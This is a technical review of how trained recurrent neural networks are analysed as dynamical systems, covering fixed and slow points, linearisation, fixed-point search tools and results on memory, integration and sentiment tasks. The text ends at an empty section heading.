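# Fixed points and low-dimensional trajectories in recurrent networks, and whether neural ODEs can recover them

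## What does it mean to treat a recurrent network as a dynamical system?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, the readings of a sensor or the successive observations of a robot, one step at a time. It carries a vector of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. A dynamical system is a set of variables together with the rules that determine how they change over time. A recurrent network is therefore a dynamical system whose variables are the entries of the hidden state and whose rule is the trained network itself. This means we can ask the same questions about it that mathematicians ask about any dynamical system, including where the state settles, which paths it follows, and how inputs move it from one place to another.

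In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) turned this view into a working method. Training specifies what function a network must perform, but not how the network performs it. To find out how, they proposed locating the states at which a trained network changes little or not at all, and studying the motion around them. Much of the later work comes from neuroscience, where researchers use recurrent networks to model brain circuits.

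### The hidden state and its update

Write h(t) for the hidden state at step t and u(t) for the input at that step. With n units, h(t) is a list of n numbers, or equivalently one point in an n-dimensional state space. A single rule, the recurrent cell, produces the next state:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), u(t))

In the simplest cell, the vanilla RNN, the rule is

h(t+1) = tanh(W h(t) + U u(t) + b)

Here W is the n-by-n matrix of weights between the units, U is the matrix of weights on the input, and b is a constant offset. The function tanh squashes each entry to between −1 and 1. A separate output layer, usually linear, converts the hidden state into a prediction or an action. Everything the network retains of its past is in h(t), so if two different input histories lead to the same hidden state, the network will behave identically afterwards, given the same later inputs.

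Two more elaborate cells are in common use, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory cell (LSTM). The GRU adds two gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the cell recomputes at every step. The update gate sets how much of a unit's old value survives and how much a new candidate value replaces it. The reset gate sets how much of the old state enters that candidate. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (Vecoven, Ernst and Drion, 2020) gives the GRU's equations. The LSTM carries two vectors, an internal store and an output computed from it, with gates for what the store keeps, what it takes in and what it passes on. When an LSTM is treated as a dynamical system, its state is both vectors together, so a network of 228 LSTM units has a state of 456 numbers.

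As the network reads its sequence, the state moves from point to point and traces out a trajectory.

### Maps and flows

The update rule above is a map: it gives the next state directly, in discrete steps. The alternative is a rule for the rate of change,

dh/dt = f(h(t), u(t))

The function f is a vector field. It assigns an arrow to every point of state space, showing the direction and speed at which a state there will move. The flow is the resulting continuous movement. A map takes each state directly to the next, with no path in between.

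Computers turn flows into maps by taking short steps along the arrows. The simplest way is Euler's method, h(t+Δ) = h(t) + Δ·f(h(t), u(t)), where Δ is the step length. Caruso and Jarne (2026), in *Analyzing rescaling, discretization, and linearization in RNNs for neural system modeling*, apply it to the usual equation for model brain circuits. The map and the differential equation have the same resting states. Any resting state that is stable in the map is also stable in the flow, but one that is stable in the flow becomes unstable in the map if the steps are too long. For example, suppose a small deviation decays in the flow at a rate of 3 per unit of time. With Δ = 0.1, each step of the map multiplies it by 0.7, so it dies away. With Δ = 1, each step multiplies it by −2, so it changes sign and doubles in size.

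A map can also do things that a flow of the same dimension cannot. Under the rule h(t+1) = tanh(−2h(t)), a single unit settles into alternating between about +0.958 and −0.958. A flow on a line cannot do this, because the state would have to pass through the same points in both directions.

### Fixed points and their stability

A fixed point is a state that the dynamics leave unchanged while the input stays constant, so F(h*, u) = h* for a map and f(h*, u) = 0 for a flow. A marble at rest is at a fixed point, whether it lies at the bottom of a bowl or balances on top of a dome. A different input gives a different rule and so a different set of fixed points. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, for example, in most of its analysis holds the input at the constant value it has during a given period of the task.

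A fixed point is stable if small displacements of the state from it die out, and unstable if some of them grow. Close to a fixed point, one step of a map multiplies the displacement by the Jacobian, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the change in unit i's next value per small change in unit j's present value. Along certain directions, called eigenvectors, the Jacobian only stretches, shrinks or flips the displacement, multiplying it by a factor λ, the eigenvalue. After t steps, the displacement has been multiplied by λ^t. For a flow, the Jacobian instead holds derivatives of the rate of change, and a displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ grows or shrinks as e^(μt). Complex eigenvalues mean that the state rotates around the fixed point as it approaches or leaves.

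| | Map | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | F(h*, u) = h* | f(h*, u) = 0 |
| Stable | every eigenvalue has size below 1 | every eigenvalue has a negative real part |
| Unstable | at least one has size above 1 | at least one has a positive real part |
| Borderline | size exactly 1 | real part exactly 0 |

A saddle is stable in some directions and unstable in others, like a mountain pass. The slopes on either side guide a rolling marble to the middle of the pass, and a nudge from there sends it into one valley or the other. Sussillo and Barak drew attention to saddles with a single unstable direction because they can draw in a large volume of states and then send them to two different destinations, which is the kind of mechanism a network needs to make a choice.

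All of this holds only near the fixed point. Pollock (2020), in *Linear Analysis of RNN Dynamics*, a tutorial for neuroscientists, notes that the linear approximation around an unstable point predicts endless exponential growth, whereas the real state soon leaves the neighbourhood and settles elsewhere. The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that the linear approximation has the same qualitative behaviour as the true system near a fixed point, provided that no eigenvalue lies on the borderline between growth and decay.

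Trained networks also have slow points, which are states that change very little per step but are not exactly fixed. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) argues that slow points should be expected because an exact fixed point would hold a state for infinite time, while training only exposes a network to finite time. Sussillo and Barak showed that the same linear analysis works at a slow point if the drift is negligible over the time the network needs for its task. Researchers find both kinds of point by numerical search.

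### One unit that stores one bit

The smallest useful example has one unit, which feeds back on itself with weight 2:

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + u(t))

With no input, the fixed points are the solutions of tanh(2h) = h, which are 0 and about ±0.958. The Jacobian here is a single number, the derivative of the update, and it equals 2(1 − h²) at a fixed point. At 0 it is 2, so small deviations double at each step and the point is unstable. At ±0.958 it is about 0.17, so a disturbance of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.002 in one step.

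Starting from 0.1, the state moves through 0.197, 0.375, 0.636, 0.854 and 0.936 toward 0.958. Starting from −0.1, it moves through the same values with a minus sign. Whatever the starting value, the unit retains only its sign, so it stores one bit indefinitely.

An input can change the stored bit. Let the state rest at −0.958 and set the input to 1. The next three states are about −0.72, −0.42 and +0.16. If the input stops now, the state climbs to +0.958 and settles there. If it had stopped one step earlier, at −0.42, the state would have fallen back to −0.958. While the input is on, the negative fixed point does not exist. *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity* (Knorozova and Ronca, 2024) proves that a tanh unit with feedback weight between 0 and 1 has exactly one fixed point for any constant input, while a unit with a weight above 1 has one, two or three, depending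 on the input. For a weight of 2, the number of fixed points changes at inputs of about ±0.53. Just past that value, at an input of 0.55, the negative fixed point is gone but a slow point remains, where a state near −0.71 moves by only about 0.009 per step.

The same memory can be written as a continuous-time flow, dh/dt = −h + tanh(2h), which has the same three fixed points. Small deviations grow at a rate of 1 near zero and decay at a rate of about 0.83 near the other two. One Euler step of length 1 recovers the map h → tanh(2h) exactly.

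### Attractors, basins and chaos

*Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) defines an attractor as the minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The simplest case is a stable fixed point, called a point attractor. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states that flow to it. In the one-unit memory, the basins are the positive and the negative numbers, and the unstable point at 0 is the boundary between them. In higher dimensions, the stable directions of a saddle often form this boundary.

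An attractor can also be a continuous set of resting states. A line attractor is like a level gutter, where a marble rolls to the bottom and then stays wherever it is along the length. The network's position along the line can store a graded quantity, such as a running tally of evidence. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) reports line attractors in networks that judge whether a text is favourable. If the line is closed into a circle, it becomes a ring attractor, which is suited to storing an angle. Models of how fruit flies keep track of their head direction use a ring attractor.

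Along the line or ring, the eigenvalue is exactly at the stability boundary, which is 1 for a map and 0 for a flow. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) reports that almost any perturbation of the network destroys line and ring attractors, and Khona and Fiete describe how a continuous attractor can break up into separate resting states. In a trained network, then, "line attractor" is best read as an approximate term for a row of fixed or slow points along which the state drifts too little to matter for the task.

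On some attractors, the state never stops changing. A limit cycle is an isolated closed loop of states. If it is stable, the state returns to it after a push, as a pendulum clock returns to its regular swing. A chaotic attractor keeps the state within a bounded region, but neighbouring states move apart. Khona and Fiete note that large networks with strong, asymmetric weights generically produce cycles or chaos. The picture of a marble rolling downhill is strictly accurate only for a special class of networks, chiefly those in which the weight from unit i to unit j equals the weight from j to i. Ordinary training does not enforce that symmetry.

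The largest Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which the gap between two nearby states grows. To estimate it, one multiplies small displacements by the Jacobian at every step of a trajectory and averages the logarithm of the growth. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) gives the standard interpretation for such networks, which is that a positive value indicates chaos, a negative value indicates convergence to a fixed point or cycle, and a value near zero indicates the boundary between them. For the one-bit memory at rest, the exponent is the logarithm of 0.17, about −1.8. A value of zero does not always mean that a network is close to chaos, because a perfect line attractor also gives zero along the line. *A recurrent neural network without chaos* (2016) shows that trained networks can be chaotic, using a 228-unit LSTM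 trained on English text and then run without input.

### Why hundreds of units may move in only a few dimensions

In a network of a hundred units, where every unit connects to every other and to itself with weight 0.02, each unit receives twice the average of all hundred. After one step all the units have the same value, which then follows the one-unit rule exactly, so the state moves along a single line in the hundred-dimensional state space. At the origin the Jacobian has one eigenvalue of 2 and ninety-nine of 0.

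Trained networks are less tidy, but the mechanism is similar. Displacements along directions with small eigenvalues shrink quickly. A factor of 0.5 per step leaves about a thousandth of a displacement after ten steps, while a factor of 0.99 leaves about nine tenths. If only a few directions are slow or unstable, and the inputs also push mainly along a few directions, the state stays close to a low-dimensional surface. Many tasks require the network to track only a few quantities anyway.

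Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to look for low-dimensional trajectories. It takes hidden states from many runs, subtracts their mean, and finds the direction along which they vary most, called the first component. The second component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. If a handful of components account for nearly all the variance, a plot on those axes shows nearly all the movement. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) trained networks of 20 units to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven kinds. The vanilla RNN and the GRU needed four components to account for more than 95% of the variance, and the LSTM needed five.

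Such counts depend on the threshold and on PCA's use of linear dimensions. A ring is a one-dimensional curve, but PCA needs two components to represent it. A direction that accounts for little variance can also still be important. Sussillo and Barak could display the memory states of a 1,000-unit network in three components, but the input pulses that switched it from one memory to another lay in other dimensions.

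### What such an account is for

A surrogate is a second, simpler model that a researcher fits to a network's activity, then analyzes the surrogate's dynamics instead of the network's. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) introduced the neural ODE, which uses a neural network as its vector field and computes trajectories by numerical integration.

Neuroscientists need surrogates because, as Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, they can observe only a circuit's activity, not the rules that govern it. With an artificial network, researchers have the complete rule F but lack a description short enough to understand.

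Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues observe that attribution methods identify the words that most influenced an output but largely treat the recurrent core as a black box. An account in terms of fixed points and trajectories aims to explain how the state accumulates evidence word by word, and what the network would do from states that no test visited. It can also reveal mechanisms that can't be seen in accuracy scores. *Approximating velocity fields with planted point attractors via Neural-ODE for classification purposes* (2026) describes classifiers designed with one stable point for each class, where inputs of that class were meant to end up. One highly accurate model instead sent a whole class to an attractor that training had created.

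## How are fixed points and low-dimensional trajectories found in a trained network?

If we hold the input constant and run a trained network, its state often settles at a stable fixed point. Running a flow backwards in time leads to points that repel in every direction. Neither approach finds saddles, because trajectories that come close to one almost always leave. Sussillo and Barak therefore turned the search into a minimisation problem that works the same way for all types of fixed point.

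### Searching for fixed and slow points

The search begins by choosing an input u and holding it constant. For a memory network whose inputs were brief pulses, Sussillo and Barak set the input to zero to study what the network does between pulses. For a network that converted a constant input into a sine wave of a given frequency, they left the input on and searched separately for each of its 51 values. The fixed points of this second network did not exist without the input.

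With u fixed, every state has a score:

q(h) = ½ |F(h, u) − h|²

The quantity q is half the squared distance the state moves in one step, so it is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. For a flow, f(h, u) replaces F(h, u) − h. An optimiser then adjusts h, with the weights held fixed, to minimise q.

This search doesn't follow the network's dynamics, so it can converge to unstable fixed points, including saddles. For example, the one-bit memory h → tanh(2h) moves from 0.3 to the stable point at 0.958. A downhill search on q from 0.3 ends at the unstable point 0 instead, because q rises as h goes from 0 to 0.44 and falls as h goes from 0.44 to 0.958.

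Since q can have many local minima, one search is not enough. Sussillo and Barak started their searches from states on the network's own trajectories, which concentrates the search on the part of state space that the network visits. In a 1,000-unit memory network, 600 starts led to 26 distinct fixed points.

Some searches stop at a local minimum where q is small but not zero. This often happens where two fixed points have merged and vanished. One example is the slow point of the one-bit memory at an input of 0.55. A state that starts at −0.958 takes 26 steps to pass it and become positive, so in a ten-step task the network in effect keeps its bit. Sussillo and Barak call such a minimum the ghost of a fixed point. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) uses "ghost" more narrowly, for slow points where every direction except the slow one is stable, so that nearby trajectories funnel into a one-dimensional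 channel.

A slow point need not be a minimum of q. Sussillo and Barak collected slow points by stopping each search as soon as q fell below a chosen cutoff. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) states that a slow point can be used for linearization only if the drift there is much smaller than the linear effect of the displacement under study. The displacement must also be small enough for curvature not to matter, so the linear approximation holds in a shell around the slow point, neither too close to it nor too far away.

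### Software and its settings

*FixedPointFinder* (Golub and Sussillo, 2018) implements the procedure as a software package for PyTorch and TensorFlow. It accepts any differentiable function that maps an input and a state to the next state, including vanilla RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs. The user supplies the starting states and either one constant input for all of them or a separate input for each. The package returns the points it found, the Jacobian at each, and a record of the optimisation. Its automated tests stopped working after package upgrades in 2022 and 2023, but it includes an example that trains a 16-unit LSTM to store three bits and recovers the expected eight stable points.

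The settings of such tools affect the results. The PyTorch package rnntoolkit has a finder of the same name and a similar design. It minimises the average q over all starts together, using the Adam optimiser, and runs until every start has either reached a q below 10⁻¹² or stopped improving, up to a limit of 5,000 iterations. It then merges points within 0.001 of each other. Finally, it computes the starting states' average distance from their centre and discards any fixed point at least ten times that distance from the centre.

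Adam usually changes each entry of the state by no more than about the learning rate per iteration. At the default learning rate of 0.0001, 5,000 iterations can move an entry by only about 0.5, a quarter of a tanh unit's range, so the search stays close to where it started. By default, the code also returns points whose q is still high when the iterations run out, so the user has to remove them. A similar tool for JAX, canns, starts with a learning rate of 1.0 and has a final cutoff of 10⁻⁸.

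BrainPy, a library for simulating brain models, has an outlier filter that removes any fixed point whose nearest neighbour is farther away than a set distance, 1.0 by default. This may suit a line attractor, where genuine fixed points lie in a row, but in a network that stores a few well-separated memories, it could remove the fixed points that represent them.

### Reading the linearised dynamics

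Once the points are known, the next step is to linearise around each one. Let d(t) be a small displacement from the fixed point and v(t) a small change in the input. Then

d(t+1) ≈ J d(t) + B v(t)

where J is the Jacobian and B is the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the input. An input change v alters the next state by Bv. After k more steps, according to the derivation in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, its effect is the sum over all eigenvalues λ of

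λᵏ · r · (ℓ · Bv)

The factor λᵏ measures how much of the effect remains. The right eigenvector r, which is the ordinary eigenvector of the Jacobian, gives the direction in which the state moves. The product of the left eigenvector ℓ and Bv is a number that measures how much of the input enters that direction.

The two vectors can differ a lot. Suppose two units follow the linear rule

x(t+1) = x(t) + y(t)
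y(t+1) = 0.5 y(t)

One eigenvalue is 1, with right eigenvector (1, 0) and left eigenvector (1, 2). The right eigenvector shows that the network stores lasting changes only in x. The left eigenvector shows that a push on y changes the stored value twice as much as an equal push on x. If an input raises y by 0.1, x climbs through 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175 toward 0.2 and stays there, while y decays to zero. A push of +0.2 on x and −0.1 on y has no lasting effect, because its product with (1, 2) is zero. Someone who looked only at the right eigenvector would wrongly conclude that y is irrelevant to the memory.

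An eigenvalue converts into a time constant by

τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

which is the number of steps after which a decaying displacement has shrunk to about 37% of its size.

| Multiplier per step | Time constant in steps |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 99.5 |
| 0.999 | 999.5 |

When an eigenvalue is near 1, a tiny error in it makes a large difference to the estimated memory. In the sentiment paper's LSTM, the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two had time constants of about 100, while the average review had about 175 words. So about 84% of the first word's contribution along the slowest direction would remain at the end of an average review, but only about 17% along each of the next two.

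The same paper checked the linear approximation against the LSTM itself. The approximation around the nearest fixed point predicted the next state with an error of around 10%, so it explains what the network does locally. Over many steps, however, the errors accumulated and the trajectories diverged, and the linearised version classified reviews much worse than the LSTM.

### Exact solutions for ReLU networks

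Some recurrent cells use the function max(z, 0), known as ReLU, where a vanilla RNN uses tanh. Such a network is linear in pieces, so one can solve for its fixed points directly. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, study networks of the form

z(t+1) = A z(t) + W max(z(t), 0) + c

where A and W are matrices and c is a constant vector, which can include a constant input. The signs of the units divide state space into regions. Inside a region, max(z, 0) equals Dz, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every positive unit and a 0 for every other. A fixed point must then satisfy

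z* = (I − A − WD)⁻¹ c

where I is the identity matrix. The solution counts only if its own signs match D. If they do not, it lies in a region where a different equation holds, and Eisenmann and colleagues call it virtual.

A single unit with the rule z(t+1) = 0.5z(t) + max(z(t), 0) − 1 has two fixed points. Solving the equation for negative z gives z* = −2, which is negative as assumed, so this fixed point is real. It is stable, with a multiplier of 0.5. Solving for positive z gives z* = 2, which is also real but unstable, with a multiplier of 1.5. If the constant is +1 instead of −1, the equation for negative z gives +2 and the one for positive z gives −2. Both solutions have the wrong sign and are therefore virtual, so the unit has no fixed point and its state grows without limit.

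With n ReLU units there are 2ⁿ regions, about a million for 20 units and about 10³⁰ for 100. Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* that most of the solutions are virtual in practice, meaning they lie outside the region whose equation was solved, so checking every region would mostly be wasted effort. Eisenmann and colleagues' algorithm, SCYFI, instead picks a region at random and solves the equation there. If the solution is virtual, the algorithm moves to the region where that solution lies and solves again. When it finds a real fixed point or runs out of steps, it starts again from another random region.

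SCYFI also finds cycles, in which the state returns to its starting value after k steps. To find them, it solves for k regions at once. It found a stable 39-step cycle in a network with 2²⁰ regions that was trained on voltage recordings from a rodent neuron. The cycle corresponded to the neuron's spiking. A search that minimises q over single steps would not find this cycle, because the state changes at every step.

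Each point that SCYFI returns is exact, but the search may miss some. Eisenmann and colleagues show that it almost surely succeeds with enough restarts, but they don't say how many are enough. In tests with a planted fixed point, the number of regions visited grew at most polynomially with the number of units in the cases they consider reasonable. They could prove strong results on speed only under certain conditions on the weights.

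Looking only for exact solutions can also miss points where the state moves slowly. If the constant in the one-unit example is +0.01, there is no fixed point, but at zero the state moves by only 0.01 per step. A search on q would find this slow point, whereas SCYFI would discard both virtual solutions. SCYFI also does not apply to tanh networks, GRUs or LSTMs. *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers* (Katz and Reggia, 2016) describes a method for networks in general, which follows a curve of states along which F(h) − h is a multiple of one chosen vector. Every fixed point satisfies this condition, but if the curve has separate branches, following one can miss fixed points on the others.

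### Learning the points during training

Even with a list of fixed points, one must still choose which to linearise around at a given moment. The usual choice is the nearest, which is not always the best. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) train the recurrent network together with a linear description of it, so no separate search for fixed points is necessary.

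The linear description has its own state, a(t). At each step an auxiliary network looks at a(t) and proposes an expansion point e, which should be a fixed or slow point of the recurrent network. The next state is then

a(t+1) = e + J(e)(a(t) − e) + B(e)(u(t) − u*)

where u* is a reference input, usually zero. The matrices J and B come from the recurrent network's own weights. Training reduces four quantities together: the recurrent network's error on the task, the linear description's error on the task, the distance that each expansion point moves in one step of the recurrent network, and the distance between the two models' states.

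On a three-bit memory task, this description could simulate whole trials with much less error than ordinary linearisation had when predicting one step at a time. However, the training also changed the network. A 100-unit GRU trained this way had eight barely stable fixed points, a different arrangement from that of an ordinary GRU. The fixed points changed to this new arrangement even when Smith and colleagues started from the weights of an ordinary GRU that had already learned the task. The arrangement hardly changed for a vanilla RNN trained to add up one of two input streams.

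This makes the technique useful for training a network that is easy to analyse. It is less suitable for explaining an existing policy, since the analysis may describe a different policy. Freezing the policy's weights and training only the auxiliary network would avoid this, but then training would no longer push the policy toward dynamics that linear pieces describe well.

### Plotting the trajectories

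Researchers usually plot the fixed points and trajectories on the first two or three principal components of the recorded states, and draw the eigenvectors as directions.

In the sentiment study, the fixed points appeared to lie along a curve when projected into a plot. To check that the projection had not created the curve, the researchers applied locally linear embedding, which reconstructs each point from its neighbours, to the fixed points in the full state space. This gave nearly the same ordering of the points along the curve.

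PCA ranks directions by variance, not by their effect on the output. Suppose two units fluctuate independently, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the other with a standard deviation of 1. The first principal component then accounts for 99% of the variance, but if the output depends only on the second unit, that component contains no information about the output. One remedy is to choose axes based on the network's mechanism. Sussillo and Barak plotted one principal component against the direction in which an input pulse pushes the state, to show how the pulse switches their memory network. Smith and colleagues built their axes from the leading eigenvectors and the input weights.

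Trajectories can also cross in a projection when they don't cross in the full state space. In a flow with a constant input, two different trajectories can never meet and then separate, because the current state determines all later states. A state that moves along a helix traces a circle when viewed along the helix's axis, so a plot of two components can make steady drift look like a limit cycle. A projection can likewise make a trajectory appear to touch a fixed point that is some distance away. For a discrete-time network, the lines between successive states are only drawing aids, and crossings between them mean nothing.

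Arrows that show the direction of motion need similar care, because those computed on a plane through state space show only how states on that plane move. A trajectory that appears to pass over an arrow may be far from the plane and move quite differently.

### Where the method can fail

The analysis holds the input constant, but the network may never receive that input for long. A network that reads text gets a new word at every step, and an agent's observations also change, partly because of its own actions. The sentiment study linearised at zero input and found no difference when it repeated the analysis with the average word vector. But that vector was within 0.008 of zero, so the repeat hardly tested other inputs.

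A network that is stable under each constant input can become unstable when the input varies. Suppose two inputs give a two-unit network the same fixed point but different Jacobians, one with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), the other with rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5). Both eigenvalues are 0.5 in each case, so displacements from the fixed point eventually shrink to zero if either input is held constant. But if the inputs alternate at each step, some displacements grow by a factor of about 4.5 every two steps.

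A search can also miss fixed points. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) starts its searches for each of two rhythms from the average state and five copies of it with small random changes. Such a search can show that there is a fixed point near the average activity, but it cannot rule out others elsewhere. In chaotic networks, even thousands of starts may find only a small sample of the fixed points. *How high dimensional neural dynamics are confined in phase space* (2024) reports that the number of fixed points explodes in the chaotic regime. *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks* (Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues, 2023) calculates that the fixed points and the trajectories occupy separate shells of state space in a standard model of such networks. Linearising around those points would then describe the dynamics in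 places the network does not visit.

Whether a point counts as slow depends on the cutoff, and published cutoffs are hard to compare because researchers scale q differently. The table shows the largest movement that each of four published cutoffs would allow in a network of 100 units.

| Source | Quantity | Cutoff | Largest movement allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sussillo and Barak, widest set of slow points | half the squared speed | 10⁻⁴ | 0.014 per unit of time |
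| *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* | squared step divided by number of units | 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 per step |
| canns, default | half the squared step | 10⁻⁸ | 0.00014 per step |
| *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* | squared step | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00001 per step |

A loose cutoff can make a stretch of slow movement look like a line of fixed points, while a strict one can exclude slow points that hold a memory for as long as the task requires. It makes sense to compare the drift with the length of the task and to repeat the analysis with several cutoffs. The sentiment study did repeat it, and the results were similar across cutoffs.

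Finally, a network may compute without using a fixed point. For example, in a chain of ten units, the first unit can receive the input while each of the others copies the previous unit's value at every step. With no input, the only fixed point is zero, and all the eigenvalues there are zero. The network holds every input for ten steps as the value travels down the chain, although the time-constant formula would imply that the input is lost at once. The fixed point and its eigenvalues don't reveal this mechanism, but the full Jacobian does, because its successive powers show the value moving along the chain.

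## What has the method shown in networks that remember, decide and read text?

Fixed-point analysis is easiest to judge on small tasks with a known solution, because researchers can check whether the fixed points make sense for the task. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three such tasks. They used vanilla RNNs, GRUs, LSTMs and update-gate RNNs (a simpler gated cell), with 64 to 256 tanh or ReLU units per network and 30 random seeds per configuration.

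### Storing three bits

In the three-bit flip-flop task, a network has three inputs that are usually zero but deliver pulses of +1 or −1 at random times. Each of its three outputs must match the sign of the last pulse on the corresponding input, regardless of the other two inputs. Each trial lasted 100 steps.

A typical trained network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three bits, roughly at the corners of a cube. Saddles with one, two or three unstable directions lay between them.

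Three independent copies of the one-bit memory h → tanh(2h) would have almost the same layout. Each copy has fixed points at 0 and ±0.958, which makes 27 combinations. The eight with no zero are stable and form the corners of a cube. The twelve with one zero lie at the midpoints of its edges, the six with two zeros at the centres of its faces, and the one with three zeros at its centre. Sussillo and Barak found nearly as many fixed points, 26, in their 1,000-unit network, which performed the same task. A saddle on an edge is stable in the two directions that hold the other bits and unstable in the direction of the bit that changes. A pulse only needs to push the state past the saddle, and the dynamics then carry it to the new corner.

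To compare networks, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each one 100 times near each of its fixed points and recorded where the state went. The resulting graphs were very similar across all four cell types and both activation functions. However, the comparison required equal numbers of fixed points, so they discarded the most obvious exceptions, the less than 10% of networks with an unusual number.

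### Adding up one stream and ignoring another

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues used a context-dependent integration task in 2013 to study decisions in the prefrontal cortex. In the version that Maheswaranathan and colleagues used, a network receives two noisy streams of numbers for 30 steps. A constant context input indicates which stream matters, and the network must report that stream's running total.

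With the context input on and both streams set to zero, the fixed points formed an approximate line attractor, which stores the running total. The vanilla RNN did the adding along a single direction with an eigenvalue of 1.

The left eigenvector for that eigenvalue explains why only one stream counts. Researchers call it the selection vector, because it determines how much of each input the network adds to the total. Adding a third unit to the earlier two-unit example shows how this works:

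x(t+1) = x(t) + a·y(t) + b·z(t)
y(t+1) = 0.5 y(t) + (stream 1)
z(t+1) = 0.5 z(t) + (stream 2)

Here x holds the total, while y and z receive the two streams. If stream 1 delivers a 1, x eventually rises by a·(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 2a. The selection vector is (1, 2a, 2b). With a = 0.5 and b = 0, stream 1 is added to the total in full. Stream 2 still enters the state, but it fades without affecting the total. Swapping the values of a and b adds stream 2 to the total instead.

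A network can switch between such settings without changing its weights. The slope of tanh at a unit with value h is 1 − h², which is 1 at h = 0 but only 0.02 at h = 0.99. A context input that pushes h close to 1 or −1 therefore nearly blocks any signal through that unit, which changes the Jacobian and the selection vector.

Context could also weaken the irrelevant stream as it enters the network. The running total depends only on the product of the selection vector and the input's immediate effect on the state, so context could select a stream by changing either factor, and an analysis has to examine both.

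The gated cells stored the total less neatly. They had many eigenvalues near 1, and when the researchers removed directions from the linear description one at a time, they found that several directions contributed to the total. The term "line attractor" therefore fits the quantity these networks store better than it fits the number of directions they use to store it.

### What different architectures and tasks share

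The third task was Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave task, in which a constant input sets the frequency. Networks of every type had one fixed point per input value, in the middle of the oscillation. Each was mildly unstable, with a pair of complex eigenvalues. An eigenvalue with angle θ rotates the state by θ per step, so a full cycle takes 2π/θ steps. The frequencies calculated this way generally matched the required ones, with small but systematic differences between architectures.

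The geometry of the activity varied much more than the fixed points did. Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured how well a linear transformation could match one network's activity to another's, and found that the networks clustered by cell type and activation function. In the integration task, a trained network could resemble an untrained one more than it resembled a trained network with a different activation function. Comparing only the shape of the activity may therefore reveal more about the cell type than about the computation.

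This universality has limits, since the arrangement of points along the line attractors differed between tanh and ReLU networks. The study also kept only the best learning rate for each configuration, so its results are stronger evidence about changes in architecture than about changes in training.

Different tasks can share dynamics too. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo trained single networks on many related tasks and found that the networks reused "dynamical motifs", such as attractors, decision boundaries and rotations. Tasks that required remembering an angle used the same ring attractor. In networks whose units could take only positive values, clusters of units implemented particular motifs, and disabling a cluster impaired the tasks that relied on it. The networks could also reuse motifs to learn new tasks quickly. These results concern sharing within a network whose weights had to serve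 every task, so they don't show that separately trained networks would arrive at the same motifs.

### Counting words in reviews

A sentiment classifier reads a review word by word and decides whether it is favourable. This resembles the integration task, except that the network has to learn which words count as evidence. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* applied fixed-point analysis to four types of recurrent cell on Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews, and sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

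In the LSTM trained on Yelp, two or three principal components accounted for about 90% of the variance. The curve of about 500 approximate fixed points was aligned with the output layer's weights. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state toward one end and words such as "horrible" toward the other, while neutral words had little effect. Without input, the state almost stopped moving within a few steps. Nearly all the networks worked this way, though the vanilla RNN trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation.

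According to this account, the networks mainly count positive and negative words. The accuracy scores allow a rough check, because the researchers also trained a classifier that ignores word order:

| Dataset | Classifier without word order | Vanilla RNN | Best gated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.37% | 92.96% | 95.84% |
| IMDB | 88.53% | 87.08% | 87.96% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 79.74% | 78.09% | 80.25% |

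On IMDB, the simple classifier beat every recurrent network, so counting would be enough to explain the networks' accuracy. But on Yelp, the best gated network made over a third fewer errors than the simple classifier, an improvement that counting can't explain. The researchers suspected that another mechanism handles phrases such as "not bad".

*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* studied a GRU trained on an artificial language in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" affected the next four. The GRU had a line attractor that stored the running sentiment total, and other directions along which displacements decayed quickly. A modifier pushed the state off the line along one of these directions, and until the state returned, the words that followed had a different effect on the total. An analysis that kept only the slowest direction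 would describe the memory correctly but miss how modifiers work.

### Sorting requests by intent

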